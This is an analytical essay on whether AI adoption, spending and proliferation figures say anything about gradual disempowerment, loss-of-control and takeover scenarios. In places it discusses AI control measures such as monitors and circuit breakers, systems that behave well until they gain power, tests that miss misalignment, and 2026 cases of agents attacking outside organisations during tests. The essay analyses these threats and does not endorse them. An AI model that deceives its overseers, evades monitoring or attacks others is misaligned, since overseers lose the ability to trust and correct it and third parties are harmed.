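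Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, the problem would move from the economy into politics, because citizens would depend on the state while the state no longer depended on them. They distinguish a milder outcome, in which people are rich but have little influence, from a worse one, in which they can't afford land, energy or food. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the worse outcome as a chain from AI capability to widespread use, then to job losses, and finally to people who can't pay for what they need to survive.

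Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how well any system, including an economy, gives people what they want. In their account, gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions perfectly. Tests of whether AI models obey or scheme are therefore not evidence for or against it.

If few firms used AI, firms and states would still need people, so that step of the argument would fail. Suppose 20% of firms use AI and each replaces 5% of its labour. If all firms are the same size and nothing else changes, the economy uses 1% less labour, and labour's share of GDP falls from 60% to 59.4%. If 80% of firms replace 80% of their labour, the share falls to 21.6%. Workers would keep nearly all their bargaining power in the first case and lose most of it in the second. One developer could supply all the AI, but much of the power people lost would then probably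 go to that developer, which is a different danger from a drift that nobody controls.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) rightly criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment would leave AI companies with fewer customers and might bring to power a government that wanted to ban their products. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this criticism by describing an economy in which AI-run activity increasingly serves other AI-run activity. But the economy would first have to get through years when it still needed human customers.

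| Scenario | Step that fails if few firms or institutions use AI | Are several developers necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, Part I | AI systems steer society more than human judgement does | No |
| Christiano, Part II | Society can't recover from failures that come together | No, and many may lower the risk |
| Production web | Automated industries supply one another with all they need | No, but rivalry between the users is |
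| Gradual disempowerment | Firms and states stop needing people | No |

### Does slow uptake leave time to correct course?

All four scenarios need wide use, so the main objection to them is that wide use will take a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long chain of causes between a better AI system and its effects on society, with many points where people and institutions can step in. They don't claim to know which harms will appear, so they recommend resilience, meaning institutions that can react quickly to unforeseen harms.

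Figures on firms support the claim about pace, since adoption has been growing about as fast as firms expect, or a little slower. According to a Federal Reserve (2026) note, about 9% of US firms planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and adoption by the end of June was in line with that. The following winter, firms expected the share to reach 22% within six months. It was 19.8% in early May, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* (2026).

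The counterargument is that anyone who uses the time to hold back will lose out to competitors. In the production web, firms that insist on keeping human workers can't match their competitors' prices. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same to happen to firms that keep strict human oversight. Christiano thinks some countries may slow down but will quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

How much competition hurts a firm that doesn't use AI depends on how much AI helps its competitors. Suppose a firm with a 10% profit margin refuses to use AI, while its competitors pass all their savings from AI on to customers. The firm's margin lasts about 21 years if those savings cut prices by 0.5% a year, and about two years if they cut prices by 5% a year.

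For now the lower figure is closer. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese report on the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, reports that 89% of firms said AI had not affected their productivity over the previous three years. For the next three, executives expected an average gain of 1.4%, or a little under 0.5% a year. If they are right, most firms can be careful without losing much to competitors. But 60% expected no gain, so some firms must have expected much more than the average, and their competitors will feel the pressure first. The interviews also ended in January 2026, and the systems have improved a lot since.

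Slow uptake helps less if nobody can see that anything is wrong. The scenario in Part I gives no clear signal, and Christiano points out that in Part II, people who are good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them. Handing work over to AI systems may also be hard to undo. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano said that there may be no other way to do the work nearly as well, and that AI systems that do most of the work could stop people from taking it back.

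The reply is convincing while AI gives its users only a small advantage, but much weaker if that advantage grows quickly. The slow uptake of today's systems can't rule out such growth.

### A ladder from access to dependence

In adoption figures, a user could be someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe last week or an electricity company that no longer employs planners, so it helps to sort the figures into five levels.

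| Rung | Question | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Could people use it? | Hundreds of millions of people, for ChatGPT |
| Any use | Have they used it lately? | 24.6% of US firms, October 2026 |
| Hours of use | How much do they use it? | 1.5 hours a week among executives, winter 2025–26 |
| Decisions handed over | Does AI act without a person checking? | About 3% of US small-business workers automate work this way, 2026 |
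| Ability to take them back | Could people do the work again? | No direct figure |

On this ladder, Narayanan and Kapoor's "deployment is not diffusion" means that access alone moves nobody above the lowest rung. They criticise a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months. Most of those users were curious people trying it out, and a year later the total had apparently grown only to 200 million. ChatGPT's weekly user count, probably the most quoted adoption figure, belongs on the second rung because it includes anyone who asks even one question in a week.

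Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of under 1% for daily use of ChatGPT's "thinking" models is from 2025 and out of date. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which chooses when to think for longer, and the use of thinking models rose sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as evidence that companies now work hard to make products usable. It also shows that a supplier can increase the depth of use by changing a default, without users having to learn anything.

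**Any use** has the most data and is the easiest measure to misread. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked US firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use "in any business function", according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the reported share rose from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* points out that use had not surged. Firms could now count AI in marketing, administration and finance. Comparing the 10% of autumn 2025 with the 24.6% of October 2026 therefore suggests that adoption more than doubled in a year, when about half of the rise comes from the new question.

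At almost the same time, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that employment-weighted use under the old question had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. So a reader that winter could find figures showing either that adoption was falling or that it had nearly doubled.

Surveys also differ in whom they count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed US firms in about the same months and found that 78% used it. They asked senior executives about any AI technology, whereas the Census asks about the past two weeks and includes many tiny firms. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) gives an even higher figure, from a survey of 2,473 people who had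 taken a Goldman Sachs course for entrepreneurs. They are hardly typical, since fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees use AI, according to the Census.

Figures for **hours of use** are harder to update. An often-quoted study from August 2024, now out of date, found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Executives' weekly use grew by about half during 2025, from 0.9 to 1.4 hours, though 28% of them still didn't use AI at all. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 63% of the business owners who use AI used it every day. That suggests a habit, but a daily user may spend anywhere from one minute to six hours a day on it.

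The scenarios begin to apply when **decisions are handed over** to AI, and the figures for this are much lower. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 15% of all respondents had fully integrated AI into their core operations. About 18% used agents, though it is unclear whether that is a share of all the owners who use AI or only of the rural ones. MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* describes a 2026 survey in which half of the workers at small US businesses used AI, and 6% of those (about 3% of all the workers) automated workflows with minimal human involvement. Most other AI users did drafting, summarising and similar tasks with it.

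Even these figures don't show whether AI made important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Following an AI system's advice is not in itself a loss of control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI, treats deference as harmful only if it has effects such as distorting the person's picture of reality or leading them to value judgements that aren't really their own.

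**The ability to take decisions back** determines whether the harm is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegating becomes an existential concern only when people permanently lose the means to revise it. The only evidence here is indirect and fairly reassuring. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of the owners who used AI had not changed the size of their workforce, and 6% had cut it, so the people who could take the work back are mostly still there, though they may no longer have the skills. 74% of these owners had no formal policy on how their staff used AI, so some may not know what they would have to take back. A firm could test whether it can take the work back by switching its AI systems off for a week.

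The rungs need not come in order. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. If students avoid radiology for ten years because they expect machines to take it over, there will be too few radiologists whether or not hospitals buy the machines. A country could therefore lose some of its ability to do without AI before handing anything over to it.

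### A few decisive users

The group behind *AI 2027* thinks that average adoption is the wrong thing to look at. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the most aggressive users set the pace and that cautious hospitals don't. Three bodies matter most in its scenario:

- AI laboratories, whose internal use needs no customers.
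- Government, where AI could help to remove the regulations that slow its own spread.
- The armed forces.

It also rejects hours of use as a measure, because the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. The second example refers to reports that the US government had used AI to set its 2025 tariffs, which the government denied.

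Most of the evidence for this argument is on lower rungs of the ladder than the argument needs. In 2025 the Defense Department gained access to AI through contracts worth $800 million with four developers. A survey found that 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, but not that AI made decisions for them. If the reports about the tariffs were true, a government would have handed a decision to AI, but it could reverse that decision the next day.

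AI Futures Project also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making. In the survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, about 12% asked for a second opinion. A gap that wide probably comes from differences in the questions and samples. The doctor on the AI Futures team describes typing in a treatment plan and asking whether it has any red flags, which leaves the decision with him.

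Some of these scenarios could still happen if only a few organisations adopted AI, provided those organisations were critical ones. Suppose a country has 100,000 organisations, and six of them, including the army, the tax office and the largest payment company, carry out 60% of its critical functions. If those six handed everything over to AI, the country could be unable to take back control, even though only 0.006% of its organisations had adopted it. Christiano's Part II could happen this way. He told Filan that, unless people are very careful, AI systems will end up running most of the militaries that matter. The political half of gradual disempowerment also needs only a few organisations to adopt AI, because replacing soldiers and police officers who can refuse orders would remove a check on the government, even if shops and schools worked as they always have.

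The economic half needs more than a few decisive users. Most people work for ordinary employers, so labour loses its bargaining power only if a great many of those employers replace their staff. The production web is an intermediate case because it needs a handful of whole industries. In Part I, a few police forces and ministries could do a lot of damage, but the scenario also needs companies and investors to chase the wrong measures.

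For scenarios that depend on AI use in a few institutions, such as an army or a tax office, the useful evidence is what those institutions let AI do without a person's approval and whether their staff could do the work if the system failed. The Census survey covers businesses, so its figures would not change even if the armed forces handed all their work to AI.

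## How a change in one quantity changes the others

Although the Census survey covers only businesses, it can be indirect evidence about the best AI systems if wider use causes laboratories to build better ones, for instance because the revenue pays for chips. Anyone who argues this way needs to explain how wider use has this effect, how long it takes and what could interrupt it. If the effect takes five years, for example, growth in use this year is poor evidence about the best systems next year.

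### Customers' money buys computing power

Better models need more computing power, which developers pay for with money from customers or from investors who expect customers later. A fall in use would soon slow progress if the money comes from current customers, but if it comes from investors, progress could continue for years while hardly anyone used AI.

Anthropic's prospectus, which it published on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public, makes a rough comparison possible. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to* (2026) gives these figures, from which the last row follows:

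| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Spending on compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of that spending | $0.50 | $1.82 |

So customers' payments covered half of this bill in early 2025 and exceeded it a year later. After salaries and other costs, Anthropic still had an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, although it made an operating profit of nearly $1 billion in the second quarter. Of the $80.7 billion net loss, $72.4 billion is an accounting charge that arose mainly because Anthropic's valuation had risen, so that part of the loss is not evidence that investors are subsidising users.

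Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so current users are paying for most of its present computing power. Its future computing power depends much more on expectations. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, while Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives a total of about $637 billion for the named contracts. Revenue in the second quarter was $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion a year. If the $800 billion were spread evenly over seven years, Anthropic would owe $114 billion a year, two and a half times that revenue. It can pay only if revenue keeps growing or investors step in, and Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed in the third quarter.

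If every customer left at once, $131 billion would cover compute for about seven years at the early 2026 rate of spending, but for little more than one year at $114 billion a year. A slump in use would therefore stop the next expansion long before it stopped the laboratory. Customers and investors also overlap, since Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and resell its models.

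Early in 2025, Epoch AI expected that computing power for training could keep growing at its historical rate until at least 2030 if AI products sold well enough to justify the investment. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend. In an earlier case, spending on computing infrastructure rose to about 1% of GDP by 2000 and then fell after the dot-com crash, even though computers kept improving.

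This money comes from deep rather than broad use. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from over 950 to over 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, so existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. Over nearly the same period, the share of US firms using AI rose by only about 40%. Some of Anthropic's growth may have been business taken from its rivals, but most of the growth would not have shown up in a survey that counts users.

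### Learning from use

Use might also improve AI by giving it experience. Narayanan argues in his slides that models have finished learning from the internet and now have to learn by doing, so adoption limits the speed of innovation. He gives the example of self-driving cars, where better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. This process took over two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the one before, whereas AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed four hours.

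In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk article written with members of the *AI 2027* team, Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans. They think building it will require feedback from the real world. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

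Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, sets out the argument step by step:

1. Models get good at what they can practise.
2. For coding, the text on the internet is the work itself. For most other work, the internet only has writing about the work. A model trained on advice about the board game Dominion may write good advice and still lose.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help where there are no examples.
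4. Simulated practice doesn't solve this, because a laboratory cannot check a simulation of something it doesn't understand. Even in coding, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on one well-known test.
5. Some information, such as what buyers will pay for, does not exist until somebody tries to sell something.

Reed concludes that a laboratory working alone would produce systems that look superintelligent on its own tests but fail elsewhere. The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

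AI Futures Project replies that this assumes AI will keep needing far more data than people do. Some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours, and the group sees no reason why AI could not become at least as efficient. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought takes a similar view in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. He expects AI to learn mostly in digital environments. If it could quickly learn law, games and drug discovery there, he argues, it would probably have found a general way of learning, and a small sample of real tasks might be enough to check it.

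The teenager is a weaker example than she seems, because she has already spent sixteen years watching objects move. Reed also asks how a laboratory would recognise a better way of learning without varied real problems to test it on. A laboratory's own research supplies some of these problems, though, and AI companies also spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. They can hire a lawyer to demonstrate legal work without selling anything to law firms. It is unclear how far this can go. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI developers, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts holds the work back. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, collecting enough data would take months, the first attempt would fail, and such delays would add several years.

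*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that growth from a research loop cannot approach infinity by a fixed date unless the time each round takes quickly approaches zero. Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. An unlimited number of rounds then fits into 24 months. If every round also needs at least three months of outside use, the rounds take 12, 6 and 3 months and then stay at 3, so only four fit. That rules out an explosion in the strict sense, but if each round doubled a system's abilities, they would still double every three months.

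Both camps mostly agree that new discoveries are needed, but disagree about whether they will take months or many years. The answer also depends on which abilities a threat model requires. The misalignment cycle needs an agent that is good at AI research and perhaps at hacking, both of which are close to coding, which Reed treats as an exception. But he told Transformer that AI research also involves skills that people learn only by experience, such as judging which experiments to run, so the exception covers it only partly. *AI 2027* later needs a system that can handle officials and build things in the physical world, and his argument is stronger there. Reed infers that policy may be wrong to concentrate on internal use, but that follows only if a system has to be good at nearly everything before it is dangerous.

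Even if Reed is right, the number of people using chatbots is weak evidence about this kind of learning. A conversation about a business plan rarely shows whether the plan worked. Developers need customers who share the results, though Reed suggests that developers might instead take over whole lines of business themselves. Their systems would then gain experience of the real economy even if no other firm adopted AI.

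### Released models help followers catch up

Once a model is on sale, other developers can collect its answers and train their own models on them, a method called distillation. The leader has already used computing power to find good answers, so the follower can skip part of that computation. Transformer reports that a smaller company can in effect multiply its compute severalfold this way, and that Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of illicit distillation.

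Suppose that "severalfold" means four times. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level in basic training by about three times a year. A fourfold saving would then equal about 15 months of ordinary progress, which is a lot for followers who are only about four months behind. But this figure is a guess based on a loose estimate. Also, training a strong model with little compute does not prove that its developer copied. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, and Epoch AI credited much of this saving to improvements in the model's design.

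Withheld models provide a possible test of whether followers depend on copying. If they do, they can't start until a model is released, so they should fall further behind a leader that withholds its best systems. If they match those systems just as quickly, they must be getting most of their progress from somewhere else.

According to Epoch AI, distillation mostly widens access to existing capabilities, unlike DeepSeek's design changes. Releasing a model can therefore add many developers at last year's level without adding any at the frontier. Money may even be reducing the number of developers at the frontier. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes two, maybe three, laboratories consolidating into an oligopoly that has the best models and the resources to build the next ones.

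Followers can also use released models as research assistants. METR estimates that AI use explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and a competitor that buys access to Claude presumably gets some of the same benefit. The benefit is smaller because Anthropic's staff use better versions than the public does, and a follower with few chips may not be able to test the extra ideas. METR measured only Anthropic, so how much followers benefit is unknown.

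### Competition lowers prices

More developers should lower prices, which should increase use. The size of the increase depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to something that has become cheaper. If the elasticity is σ and AI's price halves relative to everything else, people buy 2^σ times as much AI relative to everything else, and their relative spending on it changes by a factor of 2^(σ−1).

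| σ | Amount of AI bought | Spending on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times as much | Doubles |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | Falls by 29% |

Having more developers raises use in both cases, but competition brings in more money for chips only in the first. In the second, it leaves less money for improving the frontier. Epoch AI expects the first case if AI learns to do most kinds of human work, because businesses could then spend on it what they now spend on wages. That would be about 100 times what the US now spends on all computing hardware. If AI stays at the level of a good chatbot, Epoch AI expects demand to level off as it did for phones, since few people want a second phone.

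The price differences are already large. In AISI's hacking tests, an attempt with an open-weight model cost about a seventieth as much as one with a Claude model. Yet big customers apparently pay extra for the better system. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue rose nearly fifteenfold in a year while its compute and infrastructure costs rose fourfold, which would be hard if cheap rivals were forcing its prices down to cost.

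Cheaper AI probably affects depth of use more than breadth. Basic chatbots are already free, so price can't be what stops most non-users. A firm that pays for every question may ask ten times as many within weeks of a price cut. A firm that doesn't know what to do with AI is unlikely to start using it because the price falls, and reorganising work around AI takes years at any price.

### Dangerous abilities can lead to less release

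More capable systems normally attract more users. But in 2026 developers kept some of their most capable systems from the public, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber and the first version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Newer unreleased models are weaker evidence of deliberate restriction, because their developers may need time to finish testing.

Public access to the best systems shrank, even though the publicly available systems kept improving. Adoption figures are therefore a poor sign of frontier capability. A model good enough at hacking to worry its developer may have a few hundred users, while a worse one has millions.

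A restriction takes effect at once and lasts until somebody else offers the same ability. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a May 2026 essay that this will happen soon. Attempts to limit nuclear weapons worked to some extent because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The core techniques of AI are widely known, and they expect adversaries, especially states, to match frontier capabilities within months. Open-weight models trail the frontier by six to seven months in hacking skills, which supports their view. If a follower publishes a model as capable as the restricted one after that lag, the restriction will have given defenders about half a year.

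Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions also cut the public off from useful tools to stop a few criminals. They prefer investment in defences, although they accept that testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time. This argument does not depend on slow adoption, since an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

Withholding a model from the public also weakens two other links, because the model earns no money and gives other developers nothing to copy. Its developer can still use it to speed up its own research, out of public view. In the joint article, both camps agree that rapid gains in secret would be dangerous, and they want companies to publish information about what their latest systems can do.

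### Does wide use come before automated research?

All these links would matter less if AI research became fully automated before the rest of the economy changed much. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that the wider economic changes would come first.

Erdil and Barnett begin with the sources of economic growth. US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. They attribute roughly 0.4 points of that, or a fifth, to private and public R&D. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. Employers also spend around 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Automating ordinary work should therefore be worth much more than automating research.

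They add that research jobs are hard to automate completely. They judged that only six of 14 tasks in an official list for medical scientists could be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They argue that AI able to do all of this could already do most routine jobs.

Their third argument puts the limit that chips set on AI research into economic terms. If extra ideas can't fully replace experiments, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips will slow down. For comparison they cite an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Suppose the same value holds for research effort L and computing power K, and that each starts at 1 with equal weight. Research then proceeds at a speed of

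(½L^r + ½K^r)^(1/r), where r = (0.7 − 1)/0.7 ≈ −0.43.

With K fixed, ten times the effort makes research 2.4 times as fast, a hundred times the effort makes it 3.7 times as fast, and no amount of effort makes it more than about five times as fast. There would be no limit if the elasticity were 1. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, and that their evidence can't rule out a value of 1 or more.

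Critics reply that AI research may be among the first jobs to go:

- AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them pays even if the AI is expensive to run.
- Research rewards an occasional brilliant idea and tolerates many bad ones, while surgery, for example, does not.
- The work is lightly regulated, and AI companies understand it and have records of how their own staff do it.

AI research involves no tissue samples, so the list of medical tasks is also a poor guide to it. Critics add that economic value is the wrong measure of importance. Automated research on AI, chips and weapons could shift power between countries while adding little to GDP. Similarly, the agents in the misalignment cycle could do enormous damage while making up a tiny share of the economy.

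The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Businesses that use Claude for software and office work account for much of Anthropic's growth, which fits Erdil and Barnett's view of where the value lies. But they expected AI companies to profit more from focusing on ordinary office tasks than on research, while Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core plan as recursive self-improvement. Erdil and Barnett also argued that automating parts of research had brought only marginal gains. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has doubled, that argument is out of date for Anthropic, though a doubling is still well below the ceiling in the example. By August, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, whereas only about 3% of workers in small US businesses automated work with minimal supervision. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that automation is further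 along in AI research than in most of the economy. But Erdil and Barnett's claim is about complete automation, which has not happened anywhere.

If wide use comes first, millions of people would lose or change their jobs before any laboratory ran without human researchers, and public opinion would shift in time to affect policy. Adoption and employment figures would then give some warning. By that time, however, a misaligned system might need less skill to do harm, because people would already have handed over so much to AI. If automated research comes first, a laboratory could automate its research while most firms still used AI only for tasks such as drafting emails, so low adoption would not be reassuring.

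The ratings below concern the evidence that each link was at work in 2025 and 2026, whatever its importance later.

| Link | Typical delay | What would break it | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use pays for better systems | Months to years, shorter when investors pay in advance | Investors lose confidence, or chips and energy run short | Strong for heavy use, weak for the number of users |
| Use gives systems experience | Months to decades | AI learns to manage with little real-world data | Disputed |
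| Release helps more developers catch up | Months | Leaders withhold models or stop the copying | Weak, since its size is mostly guesswork |
| More developers lead to more use | Weeks for existing users, years for new ones | Customers pay extra for the best system, or price isn't the obstacle | Weak |
| Dangerous abilities reduce release | None, but lasts only months | A follower publishes an equal model | Strong, for a few systems |

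## Six arguments from adoption or proliferation data, checked

People who cite adoption or proliferation figures in arguments about misaligned AI seldom explain how the figures support their conclusions. Some of the arguments in this table have well-known defenders. For others, the closest published version is more careful than the one people repeat.

| Argument | What the figures measure | What the scenario needs | Verdict |
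|---|---|---|---|
| Firms adopt AI slowly, so loss of control is far off | Breadth of use | Often capability at one developer, or use in a few critical institutions | Holds only where ordinary firms have to adopt AI first |
| Hundreds of millions use AI and no catastrophe has followed, so the next system is safe | Breadth of use of earlier systems | Capability, aims and access of the next system | Fails, except for small updates |
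| Use is growing very fast, so takeover risk is growing as fast | Growth in breadth of use | Capability, and decisions handed over | Fails for takeover, holds for everyday errors |
| Open models trail by months, so no laboratory can pull far ahead | Lag between released models | Gap between internal systems, now and later | Describes the recent past and says little about misalignment |
| Only a few companies can train frontier systems, so the danger is contained | Number of developers at the frontier | Often one developer, or one stolen copy | Partly holds for races and careless developers |
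| The number of models above a compute threshold is rising, so the frontier is spreading | Models above a fixed level | Developers close to the leader | Fails, but the count suits harms that need a fixed level of capability |

### "Firms adopt AI slowly, so loss of control is far off"

If AI adoption is slow and risk comes with adoption, loss of control seems a long way off. Readers usually get this argument from Narayanan and Kapoor, who make the first half of it. In their original essay, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little productivity from electric power for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign whole factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that most benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI.

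But their case on safety is mostly separate. They picture a chain from capability to power to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone could keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power with methods from ordinary engineering. Auditors check the system before and during use, monitors call a person when something looks wrong, each program gets only the access its task requires, and circuit breakers stop it at preset limits. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because reviewers would end up approving actions without checking them, or the firm would lose to a less careful one. These methods could work or fail however many firms use AI.

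*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that a reader can accept Narayanan and Kapoor's case about labour without accepting their case about risk. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, accepted that AI would change the labour market slowly but thought its risks could justify extraordinary government action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their labour argument depends on the speed of diffusion, while their misuse argument depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability.

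So readers often infer on their own that slow adoption makes loss of control distant. A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars write about one another's work, predicted that the label "AI as normal technology" would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". Narayanan and Kapoor do leave room for the inference, though. The guide concludes that people need to worry less about how fast capabilities improve, because they can step in at many points before a better system affects society. That conclusion depends partly on slow diffusion. Their essay also sets military AI aside, which limits what it can show about scenarios where a few critical institutions, such as armies, matter most.

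Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with three *AI 2027* authors, published in Asterisk in November 2025. The two sides disagree about how fast automated research would improve AI, but they agree that rapid gains in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, because secrecy would hinder oversight and coordination. They want governments to watch for such gains and companies to disclose capability trends, the rules they try to instil in their models, their alignment and control methods, and their safety incidents.

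In the article, both sides agree that nobody has solved alignment, that AI systems will continue to be misaligned on the current path, and that tests will often miss the misalignment. They say people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and should not let today's systems run critical infrastructure or government decisions by themselves. Citing Narayanan and Kapoor to show that a secret research programme would be harmless therefore contradicts their view.

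The remaining disagreement is about how long control will work. *AI 2027* treats control as useful for weaker systems but expects it to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. AI Futures Project compares this with the difference between ordinary computer security and espionage. A good password stops most criminals, but an intelligence agency also has to worry about whether its own staff work for the enemy. The analogy applies only if future systems are skilled and hostile enough, and adoption figures can't show whether they will be.

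Slow adoption is therefore good evidence that the production web and the economic half of gradual disempowerment are not close to happening, since both need AI to replace people in many firms or whole industries. It is very weak evidence about the misalignment cycle, which could happen without any customers. Better evidence about that cycle would be how much of a laboratory's research its agents do, what access they have, and how often the controls catch an agent that testers have told to break the rules.

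### "Hundreds of millions use AI and no catastrophe has followed, so the next system is safe"

Narayanan and Kapoor make a related but more careful argument in their essay. They imagine someone telling a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that a system has to perform reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones, so organisations would weed out a machine that took its orders too literally long before it controlled anything important.

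This argument is reasonable for faults that show up in small tasks. But it concerns a system that earns trust step by step, while the popular version extends that trust to a system that has not yet done anything. The number of users also makes the record look far stronger than it is. Every copy of a model shares the same flaws, so as evidence about whether a new generation has a dangerous aim, one generation is closer to one trial than to a hundred million.

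Suppose a company has released ten generations of models, each much more capable than the last, without a catastrophe. If each had a 26% chance of causing one, the company would still get through all ten about 5% of the time (0.74^10). So at the usual 95% confidence level, we can rule out only chances above 26% per generation. Applying even that limit to the eleventh generation assumes it resembles the first ten, which is the point in dispute.

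A system that performs well under one set of conditions can also fail when conditions change. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after suspecting the illness. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected people to talk to it for more than a few turns.

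A system that deliberately behaves well until it has enough power would also produce a clean record. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They point out that defenders can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on several layers of protection. These are real advantages, but they also accept in Asterisk that tests often miss misalignment, so a history of good behaviour can't support the argument without limits on what the system can do.

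AI Futures Project objects to reasoning from an uneventful past. Its example comes from early March 2020, when the economist Tyler Cowen distinguished "growthers", who extrapolated the spread of the new coronavirus, from "base-raters", who relied on the fact that most of the world, most of the time, does not change very quickly. The base-raters' rule works in most years, but it failed in that one. The group acknowledges that it could have chosen a scare that came to nothing, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. It argues that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to act as if one were certain of safety.

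The absence of a predicted harm is still some evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI has not manipulated elections in the way many people expected. They also note that harm from flattering chatbots surprised most observers, so a society can overestimate some harms while failing to foresee others.

The argument holds best when the next system is a small update with the same access as before and users would notice the harm. In that case, mass use is a bigger test than any laboratory could run. For a much more capable system, the useful evidence comes from testing it before the company's own staff use it widely, and from records of near misses. Near misses are far more common than catastrophes, so they can show a trend sooner. The 2026 incidents in which agents attacked outside organisations during tests belong in such a record, though none became a catastrophe.

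### "Use is growing very fast, so takeover risk is growing as fast"

AI Futures Project comes close to making the first half of this argument when it calls AI apparently the fastest-spreading technology ever. It cites a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey in which 62% of programmers used AI to help write code. It adds that these numbers will never be lower. But it doesn't claim that risk rises in proportion to adoption. It uses the figures to argue against the claim that institutions will be slow to adopt AI, and its scenario depends on laboratories, governments and armed forces.

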